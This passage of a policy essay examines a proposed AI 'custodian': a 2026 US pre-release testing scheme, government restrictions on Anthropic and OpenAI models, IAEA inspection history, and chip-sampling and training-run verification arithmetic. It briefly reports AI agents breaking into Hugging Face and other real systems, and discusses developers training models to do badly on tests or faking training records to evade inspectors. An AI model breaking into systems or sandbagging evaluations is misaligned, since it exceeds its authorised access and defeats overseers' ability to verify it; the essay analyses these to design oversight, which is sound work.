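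Their first doubt gives the objection some support. An approval that covers only the tested version leaves the developer's later changes unreviewed, but covering every later change would mean the custodian has to supervise customers too. The FDA has accepted a similar gap for decades, because doctors may prescribe an approved drug for uses the agency never reviewed. A custodian could keep its role narrow by accepting such a gap, but this would be much harder to tolerate if the unreviewed use might be making a biological weapon.

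### A narrow scheme on paper

The closest thing to a narrow custodian so far is the scheme that President Trump set up on 2 June 2026 through Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Its testing provisions cover only advanced cyber capabilities. The order required officials to develop classified benchmarks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, must consult several other officials but makes the final decision on which models count as "covered frontier models".

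Developers may ask the government whether a model they are working on is covered. If it is, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developers and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Under section 3(c), none of this may be read as authorising a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for new models.

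This amounts to voluntary notice and access, with a short delay for developers who take part. The mandate is about as narrow as a custodian's could be, since it covers one capability, has a time limit and includes no veto.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order also does not define a covered frontier model. The scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers stay out, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the problem. The service also warns that a federal store of sensitive model details would attract attackers. The custodian's catalogue of old models would carry the same risk.

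Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points to a gap in the order that could make the government's role much larger. The 30-day review comes before a model's release to trusted partners, and the order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model before everyone else. A developer and the government could in principle restrict a model to those partners indefinitely. The essay also cites press reports that officials originally planned a 90-day review and cut it to 30 days to win over the industry.

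### Two models in June

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic said it had no choice but to disable both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known use of export controls in this way.

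The government did not publish its directive. According to Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic said the concern was a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's help with some hacking tasks. Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said officials had not given it detailed written support for their position.

Next, two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI had planned to release the model to the public the next day. Instead it started with around 20 partners, each of which the government had to approve, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI wrote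 that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default".

In early July the administration gave OpenAI what Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called the "green light" for a broad launch, which OpenAI scheduled for 9 July, 13 days later than it had planned. A White House official told CNBC that month that the administration does not approve releases by private companies. But the same CNBC report, which ChinaTechNews reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cites two people familiar with the matter who said the administration was deciding which organisations could use the latest models.

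Critics with very different politics called this licensing. The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the steps together amounted to a licence, though no single one did. It accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects to the president having this power without rules from Congress. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result "de facto involuntary licensing" and adds that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected on other grounds, warning in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) against abandoning a strategy of winning the AI race by favouring innovation.

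### The framework nobody outside can read

In early August the White House presented the finished testing framework to leading developers, who agreed to it. The White House did not publish the text. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) pieced together some of the framework's terms from other reports and people familiar with the process. The framework reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. One of Nolan's sources said that neither phrase was clearly defined.

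If this account is right, the mandate may have grown within two months. The June order concerned hacking, but a national security risk could also mean help with biological weapons, or something well outside any list of dangerous capabilities. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether officials intended to broaden the mandate or just used a loose phrase.

The terms may also give officials some control over internal deployment. Developers would submit models nearly ready for launch, and officials would hold them in secure conditions with detailed logs of who used them. Nolan, citing Axios, reports that a developer's own employees would have limited access during the review. Restricting staff use would make sense after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, but a voluntary safety test could then interrupt a developer's research, much of which has nothing to do with hacking.

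Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* reports that the White House told developers this in August. The omission is odd from a safety standpoint, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after release. It also leaves out the strongest Chinese models, though US officials would have had little leverage over Chinese developers under a voluntary scheme.

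The secrecy continued into the autumn. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued to obtain the framework. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know, among other things, which models the framework covered.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, predicted that this "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" would be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. Others objected to the secrecy more than to the regulation. In a post on X quoted by Nolan, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable rules for advanced AI, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only the companies know what is in it.

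### The NSA as tester and customer

"We want access to all the models," the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said at a conference in August. The remark does not establish that the NSA plans to inspect every model before release, though it shows an interest in all of them and seems to support the objection. Defense One notes that "access" could mean several things. The NSA might use a model through the developer's own service, run a copy on government computers, or test it for security. Kosiba was speaking partly about the agency's wish to use AI in its own work.

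The ambiguity matters because the NSA has more than one interest in the answer. The New York Times, cited by Defense One, reported that the agency has been trying out versions of Mythos to test the defences of US military networks, and evaluating how well the model finds weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The agency that judges whether a model is dangerous at hacking may therefore want to use it for hacking. A narrow custodian would have the same conflict, since it would possess a capability it denied to everyone else.

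The NSA's director also decides where the threshold lies and which models cross it. Mingyan Liu argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that nobody outside the process has the standing and expertise to catch a mistake. Liu proposes bringing in government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres do not depend on developers for money, and several already have secure facilities and experience with AI and cybersecurity. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

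In September the White House also tried to control who else could test the models. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until US officials had tested them. An American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems first, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute.

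A short head start for one government's defenders is reasonable if a model can find unrepaired flaws. But Britain's AI Security Institute has produced much of the public evidence about how larger budgets and longer tests change the results. If one government can decide when another may test a model, it can also delay evidence that might show its own assessment was wrong.

### Why a developer would volunteer

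A developer may find it wise to submit its models for review even if it doesn't have to. If a new model would lead its rivals for six months, a 30-day review uses up about a sixth of that time. If every developer waits 30 days, none loses ground to a reviewed rival. But if officials can release one company's model after ten days and hold another's for the full 30, both companies have a reason to please them. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, expects an administration with this leverage to extract concessions, which might serve the public at first and later become a tool for restricting speech.

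A secret threshold adds to the pressure. The law firm Ropes & Gray observes that developers may not know in advance whether their model crosses it. Suppose that a developer loses 30 days of sales by submitting a model, and that officials take an unsubmitted model off the market for 150 days if they later find that the threshold applied to it. If the developer thinks the chance that its model is covered is p, it expects to lose 150p days of sales by not submitting. Submitting loses fewer days on average whenever p is above 30/150, or one in five.

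If the threshold were published, most developers of the 37 harmless models in the invented case could see that their models were well below it and not submit them, but many might submit if it were secret. The order lets a developer ask whether its model is covered, but officials would probably have to test the model to answer. A secret threshold can therefore bring harmless models under review even when no rule requires it.

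Customers can make a voluntary review harder to avoid. Nolan reports that companies working on open-weight models fear buyers will prefer "government-approved" closed ones. Ropes & Gray expects voluntary frameworks with many participants to become the standard everyone else has to meet. Its example is California's certification of AI suppliers, which applies only to companies selling to the state but may affect what other buyers expect.

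Customers need officials' goodwill too. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes trusted-partner status as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". A bank that gets a powerful model weeks before its competitors has an advantage, and the order contains no published criteria for choosing among banks. Liu wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, to write such criteria.

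Governments can also put pressure on developers through what they buy. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax its limits on certain military uses of Claude. The dispute was not about testing for dangerous capabilities, but it shows that a state may use its purchasing power to try to change a developer's policies. Such a dispute could affect the decisions of a custodian inside the same government.

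### How much control this adds up to

The American case only partly supports the last step. The government's strongest action, against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, relied on export controls, which existed long before the testing scheme. The Commerce Department didn't need a right to inspect the models to make Anthropic withdraw them. The episode does suggest that a government with other powers can make a voluntary request hard to refuse. The Center for American Progress is confident that OpenAI had Anthropic's experience in mind when it agreed to limit GPT-5.6, though OpenAI has not said so.

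A custodian without export controls, a defence budget or influence over the tax authority would have less leverage. This is an argument for making it an international body or a small independent agency. But it would then depend on governments to enforce its decisions, and they might want something in return.

The publicly known interventions of June and July also concerned hacking or closely related risks. The worst abuses that critics describe are still hypothetical. For instance, the Center for American Progress imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and denying it to the Democrats. There is no public evidence that officials have done anything like this, but secrecy would make it hard for outsiders to find out if they had.

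In the six months to December, the government went from asking how well finished models could hack to setting dates for how developers organise their safety work. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. They are also supposed to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January. These commitments are voluntary and came out of a meeting with a government task force under the Director of National Intelligence.

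This is the case's best evidence that a narrow mandate tends to grow. But this mandate grew after a summer in which AI agents from several companies broke into real systems. Any responsible authority would probably have asked for more after that, whether or not it wanted power over the field. Officials still had no general right to choose what developers trained.

### Approval by law

Congress may replace these informal arrangements with formal powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals as of 4 December. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much more power they would give the government.

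Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent organisations for testing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them internally or release them.

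The SAFE AI Act would also let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre limit how fast frontier capabilities grow or the resources used to develop them, which would give it control over the pace of the whole field. Legislators would have voted for this power, so the centre would not have gained it by gradually exceeding its mandate. A voter might reasonably support such a power, but the authority that held it would no longer be a narrow custodian. Apart from emergency orders to halt a model, most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months.

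A separate attempt in the Senate had stalled by the end of September. Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune were discussing a requirement that developers prevent catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary might be able to ask developers for proof of compliance. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), the draft would also have let the government block some releases and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) quotes Cruz as saying that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

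A formal power to refuse approval might give officials less control than the present voluntary scheme. A company can go to court over a written refusal made under a published rule, but it has nothing to appeal against when an official telephones and asks it to wait, and it may soon need that official's help.

### Why inspectors ask for more

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the first plan for atomic control, concluded that inspection would not be enough to stop countries from making bombs if they ran their own plants. The reasons were mainly political. Each country would own facilities that it could quickly turn to making weapons, each would suspect the others, and no inspectorate could withstand the resulting pressure.

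They also thought that adequate inspection would be intolerable. By one estimate in their report, a single gaseous-diffusion plant for enriching uranium would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check on the staff as well as the instruments. An agency that only policed other people's work would also struggle to attract able scientists, and its inspectors would fall behind the people they were inspecting. The same could happen to a custodian whose testers never trained a model.

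The advisers therefore preferred controlling the dangerous plants to having a right to inspect them. An AI custodian could hardly do the same without a reliable way to identify dangerous training runs in advance.

The world ended up with inspection instead. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Iraq had accepted these inspections, but after the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors acting under a United Nations resolution found that it had been running a secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a site that IAEA inspectors visited regularly. They had been checking the material that Iraq declared, and learned little about the rest.

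In 1997 the agency adopted a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, that gives inspectors much more information and access. Countries that accept it must report activities such as uranium mining, nuclear research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment, even where no nuclear material is present. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take samples from surfaces to look for traces of undeclared work.

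A custodian that examined only the models developers chose to declare would be in the same position as the IAEA before 1991. If it missed an undeclared training run that produced a dangerous model, it would almost certainly ask for wider powers and would probably get them.

But the IAEA's wider access has not given it control of the nuclear industry. It cannot close a power station or refuse permission to build one. If it finds a violation, its board of governors can report the country to the UN Security Council. The Additional Protocol also forbids inspectors to verify a country's declarations in a mechanistic or systematic way, and lets countries arrange visits in ways that protect commercial secrets. More than 140 countries have brought it into force, and they still decide what reactors to build. This is the most important counterexample to the objection, because an inspectorate gained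 much more access after a serious failure without gaining power over the industry's direction.

The example of the IAEA is only partly reassuring. Its role stays narrow partly because it depends on the consent of the countries it inspects, and they can withdraw that consent, as Iran did when it stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021. A custodian that developers could leave at any time would not threaten the field, but it could hardly guarantee that none of them had a dangerous model.

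Thomas Hobbes gave the general form of the worry in *Leviathan* (1651). In chapter 18 he argued that people set up a sovereign to secure peace and defence, and that "whosoever has right to the End, has right to the Means". The sovereign must therefore also judge what peace requires. Hobbes extended this to deciding which opinions endanger peace and who should examine books before publication, so an authority meant to prevent war also gains the power to license the press.

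The same reasoning would let a custodian with a narrow purpose justify broad inspection. If its purpose is to ensure that nobody else has a model that can hack autonomously, it can give a good reason for requesting each developer's training records, chip count and computer security details, as well as access to the developer's unreleased models. None of these requests would be an abuse, but together they would give the custodian a detailed view of everything the developer does and many occasions to ask for changes.

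Unlike the sovereign Hobbes wrote about, an agency has a superior. A legislature can give it a purpose, withhold some of the means, and accept that it will sometimes fail. Most countries want the police to solve every murder but still don't let them search any house they like, and some murderers go free as a result. Supporters and critics of a custodian disagree largely about whether people would accept such failures when a single one might kill millions. If people would not, the custodian could easily argue that every limit on its powers was too dangerous to keep.

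### Seeing widely and deciding narrowly

The natural compromise is to let inspectors see a great deal but tightly restrict how they use it. A law could let the custodian use what it learns only to judge the listed capabilities. The law could also publish the thresholds, set deadlines, allow appeals and divide the work between several bodies. Other fields have tried all these limits, with uneven results.

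Limits on what a power may be used for are probably the easiest to break, since outsiders may not notice. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the NSA collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The FBI may search some of these communications, but only for certain purposes. A court opinion released in 2023 revealed that the FBI had misused these searches about 278,000 times over several years. Some of the searches concerned protesters and donors to a congressional candidate.

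After the FBI tightened its procedures, searches for Americans' information fell from roughly 3 million one year to about 119,000 the next. A single hacking investigation accounts for more than half of the earlier figure, so the improvement was smaller than it looks. Still, a written limit did little until a court could see from the records what was happening.

In 1999 the Washington Post reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq, which were separate from the IAEA's, to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. A developer outside the United States could fear similar spying if it had to give the NSA its best model. Ropes & Gray expects such concerns to drive American and foreign AI companies apart.

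Publishing a threshold would remove the incentive for developers of harmless models to submit them just in case, and would make it easier to see whether the custodian was treating companies equally. But developers could train models to fall just short of the threshold, or to do badly on the tests. A custodian could reduce this problem as schools do, by announcing the standard and keeping the questions secret. For example, it could publish that the limit is a 40-hour attack without revealing which attacks it will use.

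The best evidence on deadlines comes from American drug regulation. A 1992 law let the FDA charge companies fees in exchange for meeting targets for review speed. The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001, according to the US General Accounting Office. A deadline can therefore reduce a regulator's power to make companies wait, at least when it comes with money for more staff.

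A deadline can also make the decisions worse. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), found that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA researchers disputed the analysis. If the finding is right, a custodian with 30 days to test each model might pass some of the doubtful ones in the final week. The law would also have to settle whether a model can be released if the custodian misses its deadline. Allowing release would let models out before a badly staffed custodian had finished testing them, but blocking it would leave the deadline with little effect.

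Dividing the work is meant to prevent one body's interests from deciding everything. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until 1974, when Congress abolished it and moved the regulation to a separate agency. Representative Trahan makes a related argument that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". With the work divided, one body would test a developer's models and another could forbid their release, and neither would be looking for hacking tools to use itself.

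Courts can force a censor to justify its decisions. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the US Supreme Court ruled that a state board that reviewed films before cinemas could show them had to decide quickly, carry the burden of proof and go to court promptly if it wanted to ban one. Several states soon stopped reviewing films, and the last state board, Maryland's, closed in 1981. The ruling shifted the burden of delay from exhibitors to the censor. Much of a custodian's informal power would come from its ability to impose that burden on AI developers.

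Judges tend to defer to the government on national security, an issue that films rarely raise. Courts can sometimes help even in national security cases. When Anthropic sued over its supply-chain designation, a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action, Defense One reports. But the Pentagon's fight with the company, which the Center for American Progress dates to February, was still going on in August, and by then Anthropic had released newer models. If a developer took six months to win a case over a blocked release, it would establish an important principle, but the model might no longer be at the frontier.

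## Could random inspection replace inspection of every run?

A custodian that examined only some models, chosen at random, would need fewer testers and delay fewer developers. Tax offices audit a small share of returns, and the risk of an audit keeps many other taxpayers honest. Whether this would work for AI depends on what the custodian samples. It could sample chips to find undeclared runs, the records of a declared run to check that the developer trained the model as it said, or finished models to look for dangerous capabilities. Sampling would work much better for chips and records than for finished models.

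### Finding an undeclared run by sampling chips

Frontier training needs a lot of computing power, and large installations are hard to hide, which is why United Nations (2025) advisers describe chips as a practical place to verify AI agreements. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gives the most detailed plan for sampling chips.

Under this plan, each AI chip's built-in software pauses the chip at random moments and copies the part of a model's parameters that is in the chip's memory. The developer stores the copy, and the chip stores a hash, a short code calculated from the copy that would no longer match if anyone altered the copy. The developer also keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model.

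Inspectors keep a directory of who owns which chips and regularly pick some at random to inspect. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and ask the developer for the transcript that accounts for each stored hash. If a chip took part in an undeclared run, it will hold a hash that the developer can't account for with an honest transcript of a declared run. A large run uses thousands of chips, and inspectors can detect it by finding just one of them.

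Shavit calculates how many chips they have to draw in each round of inspections:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / aTC)(1 − e^(−f·Tₘ)))] × (Tₘ / T)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| s | Chips to inspect in each round | About 5 |
| p | Desired chance of catching the run | 90% |
| H | Size of the run, in operations | 1.27 × 10²⁶ |
| a | Operations one chip can perform in a day | 8.64 × 10¹⁹ (an Nvidia H100) |
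| T | Length of the run, in days | 365 |
| C | Chips the developer owns | 100,000 |
| f | Copies each chip makes per day, on average | 0.1 |
| Tₘ | Days between rounds of inspection | 30 |

H/aT is the number of chips the run needs, about 4,000 in the example, or 4% of the developer's 100,000. The term 1 − e^(−f·Tₘ) is the chance that a chip makes at least one copy in 30 days, which is 95% if it makes one every ten days on average. A random inspection therefore has about a 3.8% chance of finding evidence of the run. The chance that 59 inspections all miss it is 0.962^59, or about 10%. Spread over a year, 59 inspections come to about five chips a month, close to the 60 a year in Shavit's table.

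The calculation counts only copies made after a run has passed the legal limit, because a smaller run would have been lawful. It therefore guarantees a 90% chance of catching only runs of at least twice the limit. For the same chance of catching a run that totals 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations, the custodian would need to set the limit at half that total and inspect about 120 chips a year, which is still very few. Spreading the run over a longer time on fewer chips hardly changes the odds.

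Random checks could also catch undeclared runs that Dean and Larsen's chip records miss. If the 6% of chips that a developer might hide from those records were in the directory and kept their hashes, about 40 random checks would have a 90% chance of finding one that took part in an undeclared run.

### How many inspectors the world would need

Shavit also estimated the staff needed to catch a training run of about 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world. The estimate assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a 90% chance of detection within 30 days of the run's end. That would take roughly 232,000 chip checks a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, or about four per working day, the work would require about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

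Ten million such chips have the computing power of 30 million H100s, and the world has probably passed that. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the total was equivalent to more than 15 million H100s in January 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts recent growth in computing capacity at 2.6 times a year, which would bring the total close to 40 million by the end of 2026. With Shavit's other assumptions unchanged, the formula gives these numbers of inspectors:

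| Smallest run to catch, in operations | Inspectors at the end of 2026 | Inspectors at the end of 2028, if growth continues |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 6 | 40 |
| 10²⁶ | 30 | 200 |
| 10²⁵ | 300 | 2,000 |
| 10²⁴ | 3,000 | 20,000 |

The top row describes a run about the size of the one that produced xAI's Grok 4, the largest that Epoch AI lists, and half a dozen people could look for runs like that. But many of the Claude models released in 2026 came from much smaller runs, and a custodian would need hundreds of inspectors to look for those now and perhaps thousands in two years. Better training methods would add to the work, because a dangerous model could then come from a smaller run, which occupies a smaller share of the world's chips.

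Concentrated ownership makes inspection easier. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Inspectors could therefore do much of their work at a few companies' data centres. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, so an American custodian could reach most of the world's chips without a treaty but would need one to reach the rest.

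### What chip inspections cannot yet establish

The formula works only if the directory is complete, chips keep accurate records and inspectors can interpret those records. None of this is in place. The directory may be the easiest part, because few factories make advanced chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that inspectors check the location and owner of randomly chosen chips from manufacture until destruction. But companies have already installed millions of chips, and Shavit warned in 2023 that many older ones lacked the necessary security features and might be impossible to upgrade or even find.

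Secure recording is harder. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that could report their location, how they are connected, and how much computing a run used. It lists cost, protecting trade secrets, and resisting tampering by states as open problems.

It is also difficult to tell what a chip is doing, because the same hardware can train a model, run a finished one or simulate the climate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls it a significant challenge to confirm that chips are not being used for large training runs. Shavit had no general solution and would have exempted some chips from recording, so the guarantee would have covered only the chips that developers allowed inspectors to monitor.

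In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a device that monitors a data centre's inputs and outputs instead of its chips, recording a hash of everything that enters or leaves. Inspectors could later pick hashes at random and have a secure facility check that the data behind them match the work the developer declared. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however many records there were. The device would not directly prevent undeclared work, but it is meant to make the results very hard to get out. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

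The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that verifying compliance with rules on AI development in data centres appears possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. That seems reasonable for large runs, since most of what is missing is engineering and political agreement. But Shavit excludes small-scale training and fine-tuning of existing models, because policing those would mean monitoring people's personal computers.

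Even when inspectors examine few chips, every monitored chip has to make copies, and developers have to keep transcripts of small runs as well as large ones, because an inspector cannot tell from one chip's copy how large the run was. Shavit's plan would therefore reduce the number of inspections without narrowing the custodian's reach. But it would protect secrets better than an ordinary inspection, because developers would hand over only hashes at first and later run the checks on an isolated group of computers that both sides trust.

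### Checking that a run was what the developer declared

Only an authentic transcript would let the custodian check how much computing a run used, what share of it was reinforcement learning, and whether the training data included code for exploiting software flaws. Repeating the whole run to verify the transcript would take as much computing as the original, and would not give exactly the same model, because tiny differences in how chips round numbers add up. Inspectors can instead start from a stored intermediate version of the model, repeat a short segment of the training, and check whether the result is close to the next stored version.

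Random checks of a run's records are likely to expose extensive fabrication but can easily miss a brief departure from an otherwise honest run. If a fraction x of the segments is false, the chance that k random checks include at least one false segment is 1 − (1 − x)^k. If 10% of the segments are false, 29 checks have about a 95% chance of including one. If only one segment in 1,000 is false, the chance is about 3%.

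*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on 2,700 training runs, some honest and some not. Statistical checks on the records caught some kinds of tampering but could not tell fabricated runs from honest ones. Repeating random segments of the runs exposed the fabricated ones at roughly the rate the formula predicts. The system wrongly rejected between 0% and 4.4% of honest runs, depending on the type of model.

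These models had at most 500,000 parameters, while GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. Checking also took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, mainly because the verifier trained its own model for comparison. No custodian would have the computing resources to do that for a frontier run.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check fine-tuning with much less extra computing. A company pays a contractor to fine-tune a model, and a committee repeats randomly chosen parts of the work on its own chips. This added 14.3% to the computing required. The committee allowed for the small differences that chips produce even when the contractor is honest, and none of the attacks the researchers tried succeeded. They tested language, image and diffusion models, including one from the Qwen3 family.

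Developers will also want to keep their parameters secret from the inspectors. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeat small blocks of a fine-tuning run inside protected hardware on the provider's own premises. The client learns whether each block was correct but never sees the parameters. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that software could review a developer's training code so inspectors would not need to read it.

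Most of these systems are meant to catch a contractor who cuts corners or corrupts a customer's model. A custodian would face a harder opponent, a developer that knows exactly how it trained the model and may be willing to spend more than the training cost on a convincing false record. Shavit considered this problem unsolved in 2023, and researchers had already fooled early versions of the method. One proposed defence is for developers to commit to the training data before the run starts, but it is unclear how that would work for reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its training material during the run.

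Even with a perfect record check, the custodian could not be sure whether a model has dangerous capabilities, because a model such as Claude Mythos Preview can turn out to be good at hacking without explicit training for it. The custodian therefore has to test the model as well as check its records.

### Drawing ten models out of forty

Suppose the custodian in the invented case tests ten of the year's 40 models, chosen at random, and its tests never miss a listed capability.

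| Dangerous models among the 40 | Chance of finding at least one | Chance of finding all of them | Average number missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 0.75 |
| 3 | 59% | 1.2% | 2.25 |
| 10 | 96% | About 1 in 850 million | 7.5 |

The 96% is the chance of finding at least one of the ten dangerous models, and on average the custodian would still miss seven or eight. Finding a single chip used in an undeclared run exposes the whole run, but the custodian usually learns little about one developer's model from finding that another developer's model is dangerous.

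The custodian must test nearly every model to be confident of finding all the dangerous ones. If one of the 40 models is dangerous, the custodian must test 38 to have a 95% chance of finding it. If three are dangerous, testing 39 still leaves a 7.5% chance that the untested model is one of them. If the tests also miss a fifth of dangerous models, a 25% chance of finding a single dangerous model falls to 20%.

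Sampling works better when several of a developer's models share a capability. Suppose a developer makes four of the 40 from the same base and all four can hack autonomously. A random draw of ten has a 70% chance of including at least one of them. If the custodian instead tests one random model from each of the ten developers, it is certain to test one of them. But if only one of the developer's four models can hack, the chance of testing that model is 25% again.

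Nuclear inspectors use the same arithmetic. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material a country would need to make a bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. To check a store of N similar containers, its inspectors sample about n = N(1 − β^(1/d)) of them, where β is the acceptable chance of missing a theft and d is the number of containers a thief would have to empty to collect a significant quantity.

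The International Atomic Energy Agency has traditionally aimed for a detection probability of between 20% and 90%, depending on the material and the purpose of the check. Suppose inspectors want a 90% chance of detecting a theft from a store of 500 containers, each holding 0.4 kilograms of plutonium. A thief would have to empty 20 containers to get 8 kilograms, so the inspectors need to check only about 55. If each container held 8 kilograms, emptying one would be enough, and they would have to check 450. A dangerous AI model is like the 8-kilogram container, because one is enough to do the harm.

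Random inspection would still reduce the custodian's power over developers, which is what the objection is about. If only the ten chosen models had to wait 30 days for a test, the average wait across all 40 would fall from 30 days to 7.5. A public lottery would also stop officials from choosing which developers to delay. But the custodian could no longer issue a certificate of absence for the 30 untested models.

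### What random checks deter

Random inspection may deter many violations even if it catches few. If a developer would gain G by hiding a violation, and inspectors would catch it with probability q and impose a penalty F, the developer should expect to lose by hiding it when q × F is greater than G. If inspectors test ten of 40 models, q is 25%, so the penalty has to be more than four times the gain. Deterring a developer that could earn an extra $500 million by concealing its model's hacking ability would take a penalty of more than $2 billion.

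Su and colleagues build this condition into their system. The contractor pays a deposit and loses it if any of the sampled work fails the check. The deposit has to cover what the contractor could save by skimping on the work, anything else it might gain from cheating, and the committee's pay. The calculation assumes contractors want to maximise expected profit. Shavit similarly assumes that a developer will cheat only if it can still appear to comply. That probably describes a large company with customers and shareholders, but it is less true of a government that wants a cyberweapon and does not expect anyone to make it pay a fine.

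Deterrence also works only if the developer knows it is breaking a rule. No penalty for concealment could have stopped Mythos Preview from acquiring an ability that nobody at Anthropic had planned.

A penalty for releasing a dangerous model, whether or not the developer knew of the danger, would at least give developers a reason to test for it. Suppose a developer thinks its model has a 7.5% chance of being dangerous, the share in the invented case. With a 25% chance of inspection and a $2 billion penalty, it expects to lose 0.075 × 0.25 × $2 billion, or $37.5 million. At the AI Security Institute's average price, 3,000 attempts at each of 50 hacking tasks would cost $1.5 million, so the developer should be willing to pay for such tests. But the tests might miss the capability, and the penalty would then punish the developer without having prevented the release.

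If the law punished only developers that knew of the danger, it could make matters worse. A company that had not looked very hard for the danger would be safer from punishment than one that had tested its model thoroughly and found it.

### Choosing models by capability or novelty

The custodian could always test the most capable models and draw a few of the others at random. Suppose there are 40 models, and each year it tests the eight that score highest on a general index, plus two of the other 32 at random. If one model is dangerous and has an 80% chance of being in the top eight, the custodian has an 81% chance of finding it. With the same ten tests, a lottery that gave every model an equal chance would find it 25% of the time.

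The result depends on how good the ranking is. If the index is unrelated to danger, the chance falls back to 25%. If the dangerous model is outside the top eight, perhaps because its developer trained it specifically for hacking, the chance is only 6%. General indices are also poor at ranking models of similar capability, so the custodian would often be unsure which eight to choose.

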